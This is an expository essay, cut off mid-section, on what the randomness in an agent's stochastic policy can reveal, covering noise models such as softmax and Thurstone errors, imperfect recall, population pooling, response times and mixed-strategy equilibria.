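# Interpreting the randomness in a stochastic policy

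## What is a stochastic policy, and why does its randomness need interpreting?

A policy is a rule for how an agent acts in each situation it may meet. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each situation. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to every available action in each situation, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. Stochastic policies are common in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Economists and psychologists study the same thing under the name of stochastic choice, because people often give different answers when asked the same question several times.

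An agent that repeatedly faces the same choice between two actions, A and B, might take A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, in no discernible order. A long record of its choices gives a good estimate of these frequencies but doesn't show why the agent varies, and most of what an observer would like to infer depends on the reason. For example, a diner who orders the fish on seven evenings out of ten may have decided they like fish best and sometimes misread the menu, or may still be undecided and trying the other dishes in case one of them is better.

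### Why mixing looks pointless

Decision theory describes an agent by its utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each outcome, and its beliefs, which are probabilities for the states of the world. The state and the agent's action together determine the outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by the probability of the state that would produce it. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) gives the example of a driver who nears a stop sign at an empty intersection and can stop or drive through. The driver believes there is a 0.1 chance that a patrol officer is watching. A ticket would lower the driver's utility by 20, and stopping would lower it by 1.1 through lost time, fuel and brake wear. Driving through carries an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than 1.1, so a driver who maximises expected utility stops.

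Could an agent of this kind do better still by tossing a coin, perhaps a biased one? Write U(A) and U(B) for the expected utilities of two actions, and p for the probability of taking A. Then:

U(mixture) = p × U(A) + (1 − p) × U(B)

U(mixture) ≤ the larger of U(A) and U(B)

The first line holds because the coin only determines which action the agent takes, so A is worth the same whether the agent chose it directly or by the coin. The second holds because an average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, the agent that takes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time gets 9.4 on average, 0.6 less per choice than an agent that always takes A.

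The one exception is a tie, when U(A) equals U(B) and every mixture is exactly as good as either action alone. Zollman (2020) points out in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that a tie permits the agent to randomize but never requires it to. A tie also doesn't explain the number 70, because an indifferent agent could take A with any frequency.

The same holds for sequences of decisions when the agent observes the full state of its environment. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, notes that some deterministic policy is then always optimal, and that the value of a stochastic policy lies between the values of the deterministic policies it mixes.

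So an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to produce the 70/30 record, yet such records are common. A reading is a hypothesis about why the agent's actions vary, and it determines how an observer should infer beliefs and goals from those actions. Five readings avoid the argument's conclusion, each at a different point. If the variation is noise, the agent always aims for the better action, but errors in perceiving, computing or acting sometimes make it take the other. An agent that faces an opponent may mix so that the opponent cannot predict it. An exploring agent occasionally takes B for the information it brings, in addition to its expected payoff. A hedging agent has no single probability for the events that matter, and mixes so that the result is acceptable however they turn out. Finally, the agent's objective may itself reward randomness, so that a mixture is worth more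 than the average of its parts. Pitis defends such an objective by separating chance, which the environment imposes, from choice, which stays with the agent.

### An agent that cannot tell two situations apart

The argument against mixing can fail even for an agent that makes no errors, has no opponent, holds precise probabilities and does not care about randomness for its own sake. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997).

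The driver sits in a bar and plans the trip home. Taking the second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4. Taking the first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and passing both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and on reaching one, the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed another.

There are only two deterministic plans. "Exit" takes the driver off at the first exit, for 0, and "drive on" leads to the motel, for 1. No deterministic plan gets the driver home, because that would take two different actions in what looks like one situation. Tossing a coin in the bar to pick one of the two plans is no help, since the result is an average of 0 and 1. But suppose the driver tosses a fresh coin at each exit and leaves the highway with probability q. The driver then gets home with probability (1 − q) × q, by passing one exit and taking the next, and reaches the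 motel with probability (1 − q)². The expected utility is

4q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + 2q − 3q²

This is largest at q = 1/3, where it equals 4/3, a third more than the best deterministic plan. A fair coin also beats that plan, yielding 1.25. The two-line proof fails because the driver applies the same q twice on one trip, so expected utility is no longer linear in q and peaks between 0 and 1.

To apply this to the running example, let A be driving on and B be exiting, and suppose the record again shows 70% and 30%. Keep the motel at 1 and the disastrous area at 0, and let getting home be worth an unknown h. The same algebra puts the best exit probability at (h − 2) / (2h − 2), which equals 0.3 when h is 3.5. An observer who knows about the driver's memory and assumes that the driver planned well can infer that home is worth 3.5 times as much as the motel. An observer who doesn't know about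 it, and who assumes that only a tie could make randomizing rational, concludes that the driver is indifferent between exiting and driving on, even though always exiting is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein call an agent absentminded if it can pass through two indistinguishable situations on a single path. Following a 1957 result of Isbell, they prove that without absentmindedness some deterministic plan is always at least as good as any randomised one, so an agent that merely forgets a fact it learned earlier gains nothing from randomising. Algorithm designers use this result, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that it allows standard integer-programming methods to be applied to problems without absentmindedness.

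The driver example is known mostly for a further difficulty. Suppose the driver follows the best plan, which is to exit with probability 1/3, and arrives at an exit. Every trip reaches the first exit and two in three reach the second, so it seems natural for the driver to assign probability 3/5 to being at the first. If the driver uses that belief to recalculate the best exit probability for this exit and any later one, the answer is 2/3. The original plan now looks wrong, even though the driver has learned nothing unexpected and wants the same things as before.

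Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox and say they have no firm view on how to resolve it. In one resolution they examine, the driver assumes a fixed 1/3 probability of exiting at the other exit and asks only what to do here. Exiting is then worth 4 × 2/5 = 1.6, and driving on is also worth 1.6, so the driver gains nothing by departing from the plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry go further and argue that there is no inconsistency, because the considerations at the planning stage and at the moment of action differ but do not conflict. Whichever side is right, the calculation with the fixed probability matters for interpretation. It shows that the driver is indifferent at each exit, even though the plan to randomise is strictly better than any plan without randomness. An agent's indifference at the moment of choice therefore does not show that its randomness serves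 no purpose.

### Costly thinking and finite memory

Icard thinks the driver's case is an instance of something common. He sets aside situations in which randomising itself changes the world, such as rock-paper-scissors against someone who learns your probabilities before moving, because randomising is obviously useful there. For everything else, he finds two reasons a rational agent might randomise: working out the best action can take a lot of computation, and memory is finite.

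One reason to randomise is that thinking takes time. An agent with no time left to deliberate should take the best option it has found so far, even if that option involves randomising. The leading case is playing against an opponent. A penalty kicker has a fraction of a second to choose a side, and the goalkeeper may be reasoning one step further ahead. Choosing by a fair coin gives the kicker a one-half chance of picking the right side, however clever the goalkeeper is. If the kicker had a trustworthy probability for the goalkeeper's dive, and it favoured one side even slightly, shooting to the other side would be strictly better than randomising. Icard calls this rationale for randomising banal but unassailable. It is consistent with the view of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Icard quotes, that for every randomised method there is a better one without randomness that takes more thought.

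Jaynes's view fails when memory is finite, because more thought does not supply more memory. Icard gives the example of an agent that watches a coin being tossed and guesses how often it lands heads. The answer is either 99% or 90% of the time, with both equally likely at the start. The agent has two memory states, one for each guess. The best deterministic rule is to guess "99%" until the first tail and "90%" from then on. But even the 99% coin eventually lands tails, and the agent can then never return to the correct guess. Its guess is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, 57% after 200, and hardly better than chance by 500. Hellman and Cover showed around 1970 that a little randomness fixes this. If the agent, while guessing "90%", switches back to "99%" with a probability of about 0.03 each time it sees a head, it is right at least 77% of the time on any run longer than a few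 dozen tosses. Even a perfect reasoner with unlimited time would include this randomness when designing the agent's rule.

The stop sign example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the driver meets 35 such signs in a row and wear on the car compounds, so that stopping K times causes a loss of 1.1 to the power K. A driver who can keep count does best by stopping at 32 signs and running 3, for a total expected loss of about 27.1. A driver with no memory of earlier signs loses 28.1 by always stopping and 70 in expected fines by never stopping. Running each sign with probability 0.1 lowers this driver's expected loss to about 27.4, which closes most of the gap between always stopping and keeping count.

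There is some evidence that animals behave this way. In Machado's 1993 experiments, which Icard recounts, pigeons earned food by pressing a left and a right key so that all short sequences of a given length came up equally often. The birds learned to alternate left and right when the length was one, and to repeat left, left, right, right when it was two. For length three, the shortest perfect pattern is eight presses long. No bird produced it, and almost all ended up pressing in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tosses. The result fits the memory account, though Icard grants that the eight-press pattern is also hard to discover, so the effort of thinking may have played a part.

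His claim is about randomness that makes sense for the agent. It doesn't establish how much of the randomness in actual behaviour is of that kind, since some randomness, such as a slip of the hand, can occur without a rationale.

### The agent, the population and the observer

Each of the alternating pigeons' presses followed from the one before, so the birds did not have a stochastic policy. Someone who kept only the totals, 50% left and 50% right, might have thought they did. A recorded frequency can come from randomness in the agent, differences between agents, or the observer's ignorance of what the agent responds to, and the frequency alone doesn't show which.

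Differences between agents get in because researchers can rarely watch one agent make the same choice hundreds of times, and so they pool many agents. A 70% share for A may then mean that each person takes A with probability 0.7. It may equally mean that 70% of people always take A and the rest always take B. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows how misleading the pooled figures can be, using an experiment on snack foods. Subjects chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. For a single noisy chooser this is odd. KitKat beats M&M's easily and M&M's beat fruit snacks, so KitKat ought to beat fruit snacks at least as easily as it beats M&M's. One could suppose that KitKat and fruit snacks are peculiarly hard to compare. But Si reproduces all three figures with a population in which nobody is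 random:

| Share of people | Fixed ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

Differences in taste cannot explain every pattern of choices. Suppose everyone has a fixed ranking, 90% of people choose A over B, and 90% choose B over C. Then at least 80% must rank A above C, so if only 60% chose A over C, that would need another explanation.

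Individuals also vary in their own choices. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report an experiment of their own in which subjects answered the same question several times in a row. Although subjects knew the question was being repeated, 71% of them gave different answers at least once, almost always on questions where neither option was clearly better. Pooling different people's answers cannot produce this result, and forgetting or a slow change of taste is an unlikely cause because the repetitions were back to back.

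The observer's ignorance is harder to rule out. Suppose the agent takes A on dry days and B on wet ones, 30% of days are wet, and the observer's notes leave out the weather. The observer records A 70% of the time and B 30%, but the policy is deterministic and the split reflects only how often days are wet. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) builds both complications into one model of choice data. The model has hidden types, which may be different people or one person at different times, and an unobserved random state that affects every type.

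Whether apparent randomness belongs to the agent or reflects the observer's ignorance can also depend on how closely the observer looks. Icard cites studies in which the exact timing of cortical neurons' firing looked random to researchers who knew only the stimulus. Other work found that the voltage across the cell's membrane almost completely determined the firing.

The three cases differ in how we should predict the next choice of an agent that took A yesterday. If 70% is the share of agents with a fixed preference for A, this agent will take A again today. If the choice depends on the weather, a forecast improves the prediction, and yesterday's action helps only to the extent that wet days tend to follow wet days. If the agent randomises independently each time, the probability of A stays at 0.7 whatever its history or the forecast. Only in this last case does it make sense to ask what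 the agent gains by randomising, or what is going wrong inside it.

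## What do choice frequencies reveal if the randomness is noise in the agent's decisions?

If the randomness is noise, the agent with the 70/30 record always tries to take the better action but sometimes fails. Psychologists and economists have often assumed this by default. The assumption is convenient for an observer because the frequency of an agent's mistakes may indicate how far apart its options are in value. People rarely confuse a penny with a fortune, but they often misjudge which of two similar things they would like more. How much an observer can learn from the frequency depends on what kind of mistakes the agent makes.

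### Three models of error

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the oldest model in 1927. Each option has a fixed utility u. At the moment of choice the agent senses that utility plus a random error, and takes whichever option seems larger. In the version Thurstone called Case V, the errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every option. The agent then takes A unless the errors favour B by more than the real gap:

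P(A) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Since Φ(0.52) is 0.7, the 70/30 record implies that A is better by 0.52 s. Economists call this the probit model. Thurstone had no strong reason for picking the normal distribution, and suggested trying others.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce started in 1959 from the choice probabilities themselves. In Luce's rule every option has a positive weight, and the agent takes it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight on the menu. The 70/30 record makes A's weight 7/3 of B's. That ratio stays the same whatever else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. If the weight grows exponentially with utility, Luce's rule becomes softmax, also called logit or Boltzmann choice:

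P(A) = exp(βu_A) / (exp(βu_A) + exp(βu_B))

The inverse temperature β measures how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in utility. At β = 0 the agent chooses each option with equal probability, and when β is large it almost always takes the better option. Dividing P(A) by P(B) and taking logarithms gives β(u_A − u_B) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, so A's utility is higher than B's by about 0.85/β.

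In the constant-error or "tremble" model, the agent knows which option is better but picks at random with a fixed probability w. Half of the random picks land on A, so P(A) = 1 − w/2, and a 70% share for A requires w = 0.6. We can infer from the frequencies that A is better, but not by how much.

The models also make different predictions for a new pair. Suppose the agent takes B over a third option, C, 70% of the time as well.

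| Model | What 70/30 implies | Predicted share of A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | A is better by 0.52 standard deviations of the noise difference | 85.3% |
| Softmax | A is better by 0.85/β | 84.5% |
| Tremble | A is better, and 60% of choices are random | 70% |

An observer would need thousands of choices to separate 85.3% from 84.5%. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) mentions a large set of pairwise choices, collected by Dawkins in 1969, that both models fit very well. But neither model fits everything. Applied to the pooled snack choices in Si's experiment, softmax predicts that people would choose KitKat over fruit snacks 88% of the time, but they did so 61% of the time.

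Trembling is easier to test, because a trembler errs as often on easy choices as on hard ones. People err less often on easy choices. In a review, *Noise in Cognition* (2025), Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues report that people reverse about 25% of their choices when they face the same two gambles again and the gambles have similar expected values. When one gamble was better for anyone who prefers more money to less, people were inconsistent only 2.39% of the time in one experiment and 5.48% in another. For example, a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 is better than a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. An agent with a 70/30 record reverses itself on 42% of repetitions, so if people are any guide, trembling explains very little of that inconsistency.

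Softmax has difficulty explaining the same result. The two gambles in the example differ by only £1 in expected value, so a softmax agent that valued gambles by their expected value would be as erratic here as on any other pair £1 apart. Sanborn and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the utility function varies from one choice to the next. If every version of the function prefers more money to less, the agent never gets the easy pair wrong but still wavers between gambles that trade risk against reward.

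### Why Gumbel errors produce softmax

Luce's rule makes no mention of errors, but one particular distribution of errors produces it exactly. This is the Gumbel or double exponential distribution, in which an error X falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). It looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Yellott's proof, which follows earlier work by Holman and Marley, turns the choice into a race:

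1. Let Y be a waiting time with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1, like the wait for a radioactive atom to decay. The chance that Y exceeds y is exp(−y). It follows that −ln Y has the Gumbel distribution.
2. Measure utilities in units of the noise, so that the agent senses βu + X for each option. Write v for exp(βu) and −ln Y for X. What the agent senses is then ln(v/Y).
3. The option with the largest v/Y is the one with the smallest Y/v. That quantity is another exponential waiting time, for an event that happens at rate v. The agent therefore takes whichever option's event happens first.
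4. Option i wins the race at time y if its event happens then and no other event has happened yet. Adding up over all possible times gives

P(i) = ∫ v_i exp(−v_i y) × exp(−(sum of the other v's) y) dy = v_i / (sum of all v's)

The last expression is Luce's rule, and with v = exp(βu) it is softmax.

When there are only two options, other error distributions can produce the same choice frequencies as the Gumbel. Only the difference between the two errors affects the choice, and Yellott shows that distributions other than the Gumbel can give that difference the same distribution. With three or more options, if the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, choices satisfy IIA only when that distribution is Gumbel. Yellott also conjectured that choices among three options would be enough to distinguish any two types of error distribution, but later found a counterexample.

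IIA does not constrain the running example, which has only two options. As Pitis notes, with two actions any increasing function of the utility gap would satisfy IIA. An observer who reports a gap of 0.85/β has therefore assumed the shape of the errors, and more choices between A and B would not test that assumption.

### Mistakes or changing tastes

Economists mostly use the same formula for a different kind of agent. In the random utility models that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, the agent always takes the best option, but each option's utility includes a random term that changes from one choice to the next. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) describes this term as a part of utility that the agent observes and the analyst doesn't. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) treats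 it more broadly, as the analyst's uncertainty about the utilities from any cause.

The two interpretations predict the same frequencies and disagree about what is good for the agent. Suppose someone takes option B away. If choosing B was always a mistake, the agent had been losing 0.85/β on 30% of its choices, so it gains 0.25/β per choice on average. If the agent chose B only when B really was better that day, it loses by the change. With Gumbel terms, the expected utility of the best available option is, up to a constant,

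ln(exp(βu_A) + exp(βu_B)) / β

a formula that appears in *Nested logit models*, a set of lecture slides from the Swiss university EPFL. For the 70/30 agent this is 0.36/β more than A alone is worth. So the same record supports removing B in one case and keeping it in the other.

### A careful agent with little at stake

Softmax choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the utility gap, which the 70/30 record fixes at 0.85. A careful agent with a β of 8.5 per dollar, for whom A is worth 10 cents more than B, has the same choice probabilities as a careless agent with a β of 0.085 per dollar, for whom A is worth $10 more. Both take A 70% of the time, however many choices we observe.

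The normal model has the same problem, since it measures the gap in standard deviations of the noise, which nobody has measured. The usual solution is to choose a unit, as Van der Laan and colleagues do by setting the noise scale to 1 and expressing rewards in multiples of it. This works for comparing one agent's options if its noise stays constant. If that agent takes C over D 84.5% of the time, the gap between C and D is twice the gap between A and B. The choice of unit does matter when comparing agents, because someone who takes A 90% of the time may care more about the difference than someone who takes it 70% of the time, or may just be paying more attention.

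Money can sometimes provide the missing scale. An experimenter could add cash to B until the agent chooses each option half the time. If that takes $2, the original gap was worth $2 and β is 0.42 per dollar. But this method assumes that β stays the same as the payments change. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that the brain balances how precisely it represents value against the energy this precision requires. An agent that struck this balance well would presumably represent value more precisely when more was at stake, so its β would rise with the payments.

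Sequences of decisions leave a further ambiguity about the agent's reward. One could assign any number c to each state of the environment, then at every step add the current state's c to the reward and subtract the next state's c, discounted by one step. Over a whole run these changes cancel, apart from the c of the starting state, which the agent can't affect. The agent behaves the same with or without them, so its behaviour can't show whether they were part of its reward. Van der Laan and colleagues find that, despite this ambiguity, if the softmax model holds, an observer can use the logarithm of each choice probability in place of the reward and still get the right differences in value between policies, in units of the noise. In the running example the logarithms are −0.36 for A and −1.20 for B, which again differ by 0.85 before rounding.

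### The red bus and the blue bus

Let A be driving to work and B taking a blue bus, again at 70% and 30%. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. Commuters don't care about the colour, so they should take the two buses equally often. IIA keeps the ratio of driving to the blue bus at 7 to 3. Together, these conditions give probabilities of 7/13 for driving and 3/13 for each bus, so the share of trips by car falls from 70% to 54% even though commuters have gained only a choice of bus colour.

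Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection to Luce's rule in 1960. Betancourt points out that the prediction would be reasonable if the extra bus shortened waits or freed up seats. If it does neither, we would expect 70% to drive and 15% to take each bus. An observer who applied softmax to those figures would conclude that driving beats the blue bus by ln(70/15)/β = 1.54/β. The estimated gap would almost double, although neither the car nor the blue bus has changed.

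The cause is the assumption that errors are independent. The softmax model gives the red bus its own error, so buses have two chances to look better than driving. In reality, whatever makes a commuter overrate the blue bus this morning would make them overrate the red one too. Yellott gives a related example in which duplicates cause no problem. A person chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then between ten identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should stay the same, and the Gumbel is the only distribution of independent errors that guarantees this for any utilities and any number of copies. The probability stays the same because copying every drink equally gives each the same advantage, whereas adding the red bus copies only one of the commuter's options.

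McFadden's nested logit model repairs the problem by putting similar options into groups, or nests. The agent chooses between groups with one inverse temperature, μ, and within the group of buses with another, β_b. The value of the group is the softmax version of a maximum:

value of buses = ln(exp(β_b u_blue) + exp(β_b u_red)) / β_b = u_bus + ln(2)/β_b

The second bus adds the term ln(2)/β_b. If β_b equals μ, the model is ordinary softmax and 54% drive. If β_b is four times μ, 66% drive. As β_b becomes very large, the term approaches zero and the share who drive returns to 70%.

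The repair requires the observer to know which options belong together, which is obvious with buses but can be harder in other cases. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax puts 91% of the probability on those ten, which are really a single answer. Pitis also suggests a simple check for whether IIA holds: track the ratio of two options' choice probabilities while adding and removing other options.

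### Where the noise enters

An error can enter a decision at several stages. A diner who prefers the fish but orders the lamb may have misread the menu (an error of perception), drawn the wrong conclusion from the waiter's remarks about the day's catch (inference), briefly fancied lamb (valuation), or said the wrong word (action). A choice that follows a misreading or a bad inference is still a good guide to what the diner believed at that moment. A passing fancy for lamb changes what the diner wants but not what they believe. The wrong word reveals neither beliefs nor wants, and the diner would correct it if the waiter repeated the order back.

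If the noise is in perception or inference, an agent that chooses A 70% of the time does so because it judges A to be better on those occasions. The 70% doesn't measure the agent's confidence that A is better, because the agent could be almost certain of its judgment every time and still be wrong three times in ten.

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, ran an experiment that separated perception, inference and action to find where people lose accuracy. Participants saw between 2 and 16 striped patterns, about three per second, which represented cards from one of two decks, and had to choose the deck. The stripes tended to tilt in different directions in the two decks, but with a lot of overlap. The best strategy is to convert each card's tilt into evidence for one deck or the other, add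 up the evidence, and pick the deck with the larger total. Participants did worse than this strategy would have done.

Noise affects choices differently depending on where it enters the decision. Noise in the final selection enters once per trial, so it should be no larger after 16 cards than after 2. But the variability of participants' choices grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, which ruled out selection as the only source. Noise in perception would also grow with each card, but it could explain the data only if participants were unable to distinguish tilts less than about 19 degrees apart. In a version with three decks and the same patterns, that figure rose to 23 degrees.

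A second experiment measured perception directly. On half of the trials, a tone signaled that participants should classify only the last card. They could reliably distinguish tilts of about 2.4 degrees, but perceptual noise could explain their errors on the full task only if that threshold were 21 degrees. When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted all three kinds of noise together, noise in inference accounted for 89% of the excess variability in one experiment and 96% in the other. Noise in selection accounted for about 5% and 3%.

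In a third experiment, participants saw each sequence of cards again later in the session without being told it was a repeat. This separated errors from a faulty but consistent method, which would produce the same answer both times, from errors due to imprecise calculations, which often would not. About a third of the shortfall came from consistent biases, such as giving too much weight to the most recent cards. The other two thirds was random, and was equivalent to losing nearly 30% of the information in every card.

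Drugowitsch and colleagues modelled selection noise as a softmax choice based on the accumulated evidence. Most models put the noise at this stage, but in this task the stage contributed almost nothing. Softmax may still fit the choices well at any one sequence length, but its β then isn't a fixed trait of the person. With noise on every card, going from 4 cards to 16 roughly doubles the standard deviation of the total error, so the fitted β would drop by about half. Nothing in the experiment depended on participants' tastes, so it doesn't test valuation and can't show how much of a diner's variability comes from changing appetite.

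Later work supports the main finding and limits it. Sanborn and colleagues describe a visual search study that found computational errors of a similar size when people had unlimited viewing time, but a larger share of perceptual noise when viewing time was limited. Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart (2022), in *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, used another sequential task and accounted for participants' visual errors. Perfect inference would have been right 87% of the time, and participants were right 77% of the time. A shortfall like this doesn't show that people use the wrong method, because they may be carrying out the correct one imprecisely. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* makes this point and adds that many earlier studies never tested for it.

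People also seem to be unaware of some of this noise. In six experiments by Herce Castañón and colleagues, participants judged the average tilt of a group of patterns. When the patterns were faint, participants adjusted almost optimally for the difficulty of seeing them. When the patterns were clear but varied too much to average easily, participants became overconfident and did not skip trials that were objectively difficult. So an agent whose perception is noisy may know that its judgement is unreliable, but one whose inference is noisy may be confident in a judgement it would have made differently a minute later.

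Noise can also affect more than one choice. Sanborn and colleagues discuss experiments in which people learned the value of options from experience, and the best-fitting model had noise in the learning itself. An error in learning stays in the agent's estimate and affects later choices, while an error in carrying out a choice affects only that choice. A run of B's is therefore some evidence that the noise is in the agent's estimates rather than its actions.

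### What response times add

Choices alone can't separate a careful agent with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake, but the time they take might. The standard tool is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 as a theory of memory retrieval. The agent accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better. The running total starts at zero and drifts towards A at an average rate v, while random fluctuations push it up and down. The agent takes A when the total reaches +a, and B when it reaches −a. The threshold a represents caution, and the drift v is larger when the options are further apart. If the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1 after one second, then

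P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The choice probability is again a softmax, where v depends on the utility gap and 2a plays the role of β. A 70/30 record fixes the product of a and v at 0.42, and the average decision time then determines their individual values. If the agent takes one second on average, a is about 1.03 and v about 0.41. If it takes four seconds, a is about 2.06 and v about 0.21. The slower agent is twice as cautious and gets half as much evidence per second, but its choice frequencies are the same as the faster agent's.

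*Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* reports that people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex earned as much reward as others in a strategic game but took longer to decide. The study fitted a combined drift-diffusion and learning model to accuracy and response times together to find out which part of the decision process had changed.

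Response times don't remove the scale problem entirely. If the drift, the threshold and the fluctuations all doubled, neither the choices nor the times would change, so the formulas above set the size of the fluctuations to 1 by convention. A low v can therefore mean that the agent sees little difference between A and B, or that it sees a large difference but the fluctuations are also large. Recorded times also include the time needed to see the options and press a button, which the observer has to estimate and subtract.

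## What do choice frequencies reveal if the agent is mixing so that an opponent cannot predict it?

An agent that chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% may be varying its choices on purpose so that an opponent can't predict them. In that case, A and B are worth the same to the agent, and the 70% depends on what the opponent stands to gain. So the 70% isn't evidence that A is better for the agent, as it would be if the variation were noise.

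### The guessing game

Suppose that an opponent tries to guess each choice before seeing it. The opponent earns a for correctly guessing A, b for correctly guessing B, and nothing for a wrong guess. The agent wants the guess to be wrong. If the agent takes A with probability p, then on average

guessing A earns p × a

guessing B earns (1 − p) × b

If guessing A earns more, the opponent should always guess A. But then the agent should always take B, so the opponent should switch to guessing B, and the cycle repeats. It stops only if the two guesses earn the same, which happens when p = b / (a + b). A 70/30 mix therefore requires 0.7a = 0.3b. For example, if a is 3 and b is 7, either guess earns 2.1 on average. The agent takes B less often because the opponent gains more by catching it there.

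This situation is a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which players randomise and none could do better by changing only its own strategy. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, prove that every action a player uses in such an equilibrium must be a best response to what the others do. Otherwise, the player could gain by shifting probability to a better action. So all the actions in the mix must be equally good for the player.

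The agent's own payoffs don't determine its 70/30 mix. Suppose it earns c for taking A undetected, d for taking B undetected, and nothing if the opponent guesses right. If the opponent guesses A with probability q, the agent is indifferent when (1 − q)c = qd. Doubling c changes q but not the agent's mix. To learn about the agent's goals, an observer therefore needs a record of the opponent's guesses, or at least the agent's belief about them. If the agent expects a guess of A 60% of the time, then 0.4c = 0.6d, and escaping at A is worth 1.5 times as much to it as escaping at B. A zero-sum game is an exception because the agent loses exactly what the opponent gains, so choice frequencies that reflect the opponent's payoffs also reflect the agent's.

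Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this with a soldier on night guard, who may sleep, and an officer, who may inspect. The soldier sleeps half the time, even if the punishment becomes much harsher, because the officer then inspects less, about one night in 13, which leaves the soldier indifferent again. But if the officer's payoff for catching a sleeper rises from 1 to 9, the soldier sleeps only 10% of the time. An observer might attribute the improvement to a new fear of punishment, when only the officer's incentives have changed.

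Real players don't always follow this logic. The same notes report results for a zero-sum guessing game in which the guesser wins 2 for catching A and 1 for catching B. Both players should choose A a third of the time, but 18% of the 1,780 people in the agent's role chose A, and 65% of the 2,049 guessers guessed it. Applying the indifference condition to the agents' choices would suggest that the guesser's prize for A was 4.6 times the prize for B, when it was only twice as large. Applying it to the guessers' choices would suggest that the agent had less to lose at A than at B, when it had twice as much to lose. The guessers seem to have gone for the bigger prize. Quantal response equilibrium, a model of noisy play, allows for this own-payoff effect.

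### What is random in a mixed strategy?

An agent that is indifferent between two actions has no reason of its own to mix them 70/30 rather than 50/50, but the equilibrium fails if it departs from 70/30. Game theorists have proposed several explanations for the 70/30 ratio, and they disagree about what the probabilities describe.

In the oldest account, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the agent deliberately uses a random device. *Best-Response Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2020) explains that this protects the agent because an opponent can't find out an action that the agent itself doesn't know yet. Learning the probabilities wouldn't help the opponent either. In the zero-sum game with a = 3 and b = 7, an agent whose opponent knows its policy loses 3 per round by always taking A, 3.5 by tossing a fair coin, and 2.1 by mixing 70/30. An agent that expects its opponent to learn its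 policy therefore strictly prefers 70/30.

Osborne and Rubinstein accept that people sometimes randomise on purpose, but think mixed-strategy equilibrium misses their reasons for doing it. A tax authority that audits at random wants taxpayers to know its policy and cares which audit rate it uses, whereas in the equilibrium it would be indifferent. They also doubt that a child playing matching pennies with fingers is randomising. They think the child is more likely to be guessing what the other player will do, or trying to mislead them.

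The 70% could also be the share of a population that always takes one action, while the rest always take another. An opponent who meets a random member faces the same odds as against a single agent who randomises. No individual needs to randomise or even think, so this account can cover animals, whose behaviour may be inherited. But a population need not stay at its equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein give a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties pay both players a small bonus. The only equilibrium is equal thirds, but mutants that always play rock can spread because they do as well as everyone else against the majority and better when they meet each other.

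*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) places the randomness in the other player's beliefs. The agent picks a definite action, and 70% is the probability that the opponent gives to A. The paper proves that if two players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know what each expects the other to do, their beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. If the agent also thinks the opponent might make either guess, then both guesses must be best for the opponent given the opponent's beliefs, which is true only if the opponent gives A a probability of 0.7. Osborne and Rubinstein object that this theory predicts only that the agent will take some action that is best given the equilibrium beliefs. The agent could take A every time, as long as the opponent went on believing in 70%. The agent's frequencies therefore reflect the opponent's stakes only if the opponent's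 beliefs match what the agent actually does.

In 1973, John Harsanyi answered that players have small private reasons for what they do. Suppose the agent earns 1 whenever it escapes, and the opponent still earns 3 or 7 for a correct guess. The agent also gets a private bonus of ε × x for taking A, where x is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 each round and only the agent sees it. The opponent gets a similar private bonus, ε × y, for guessing A.

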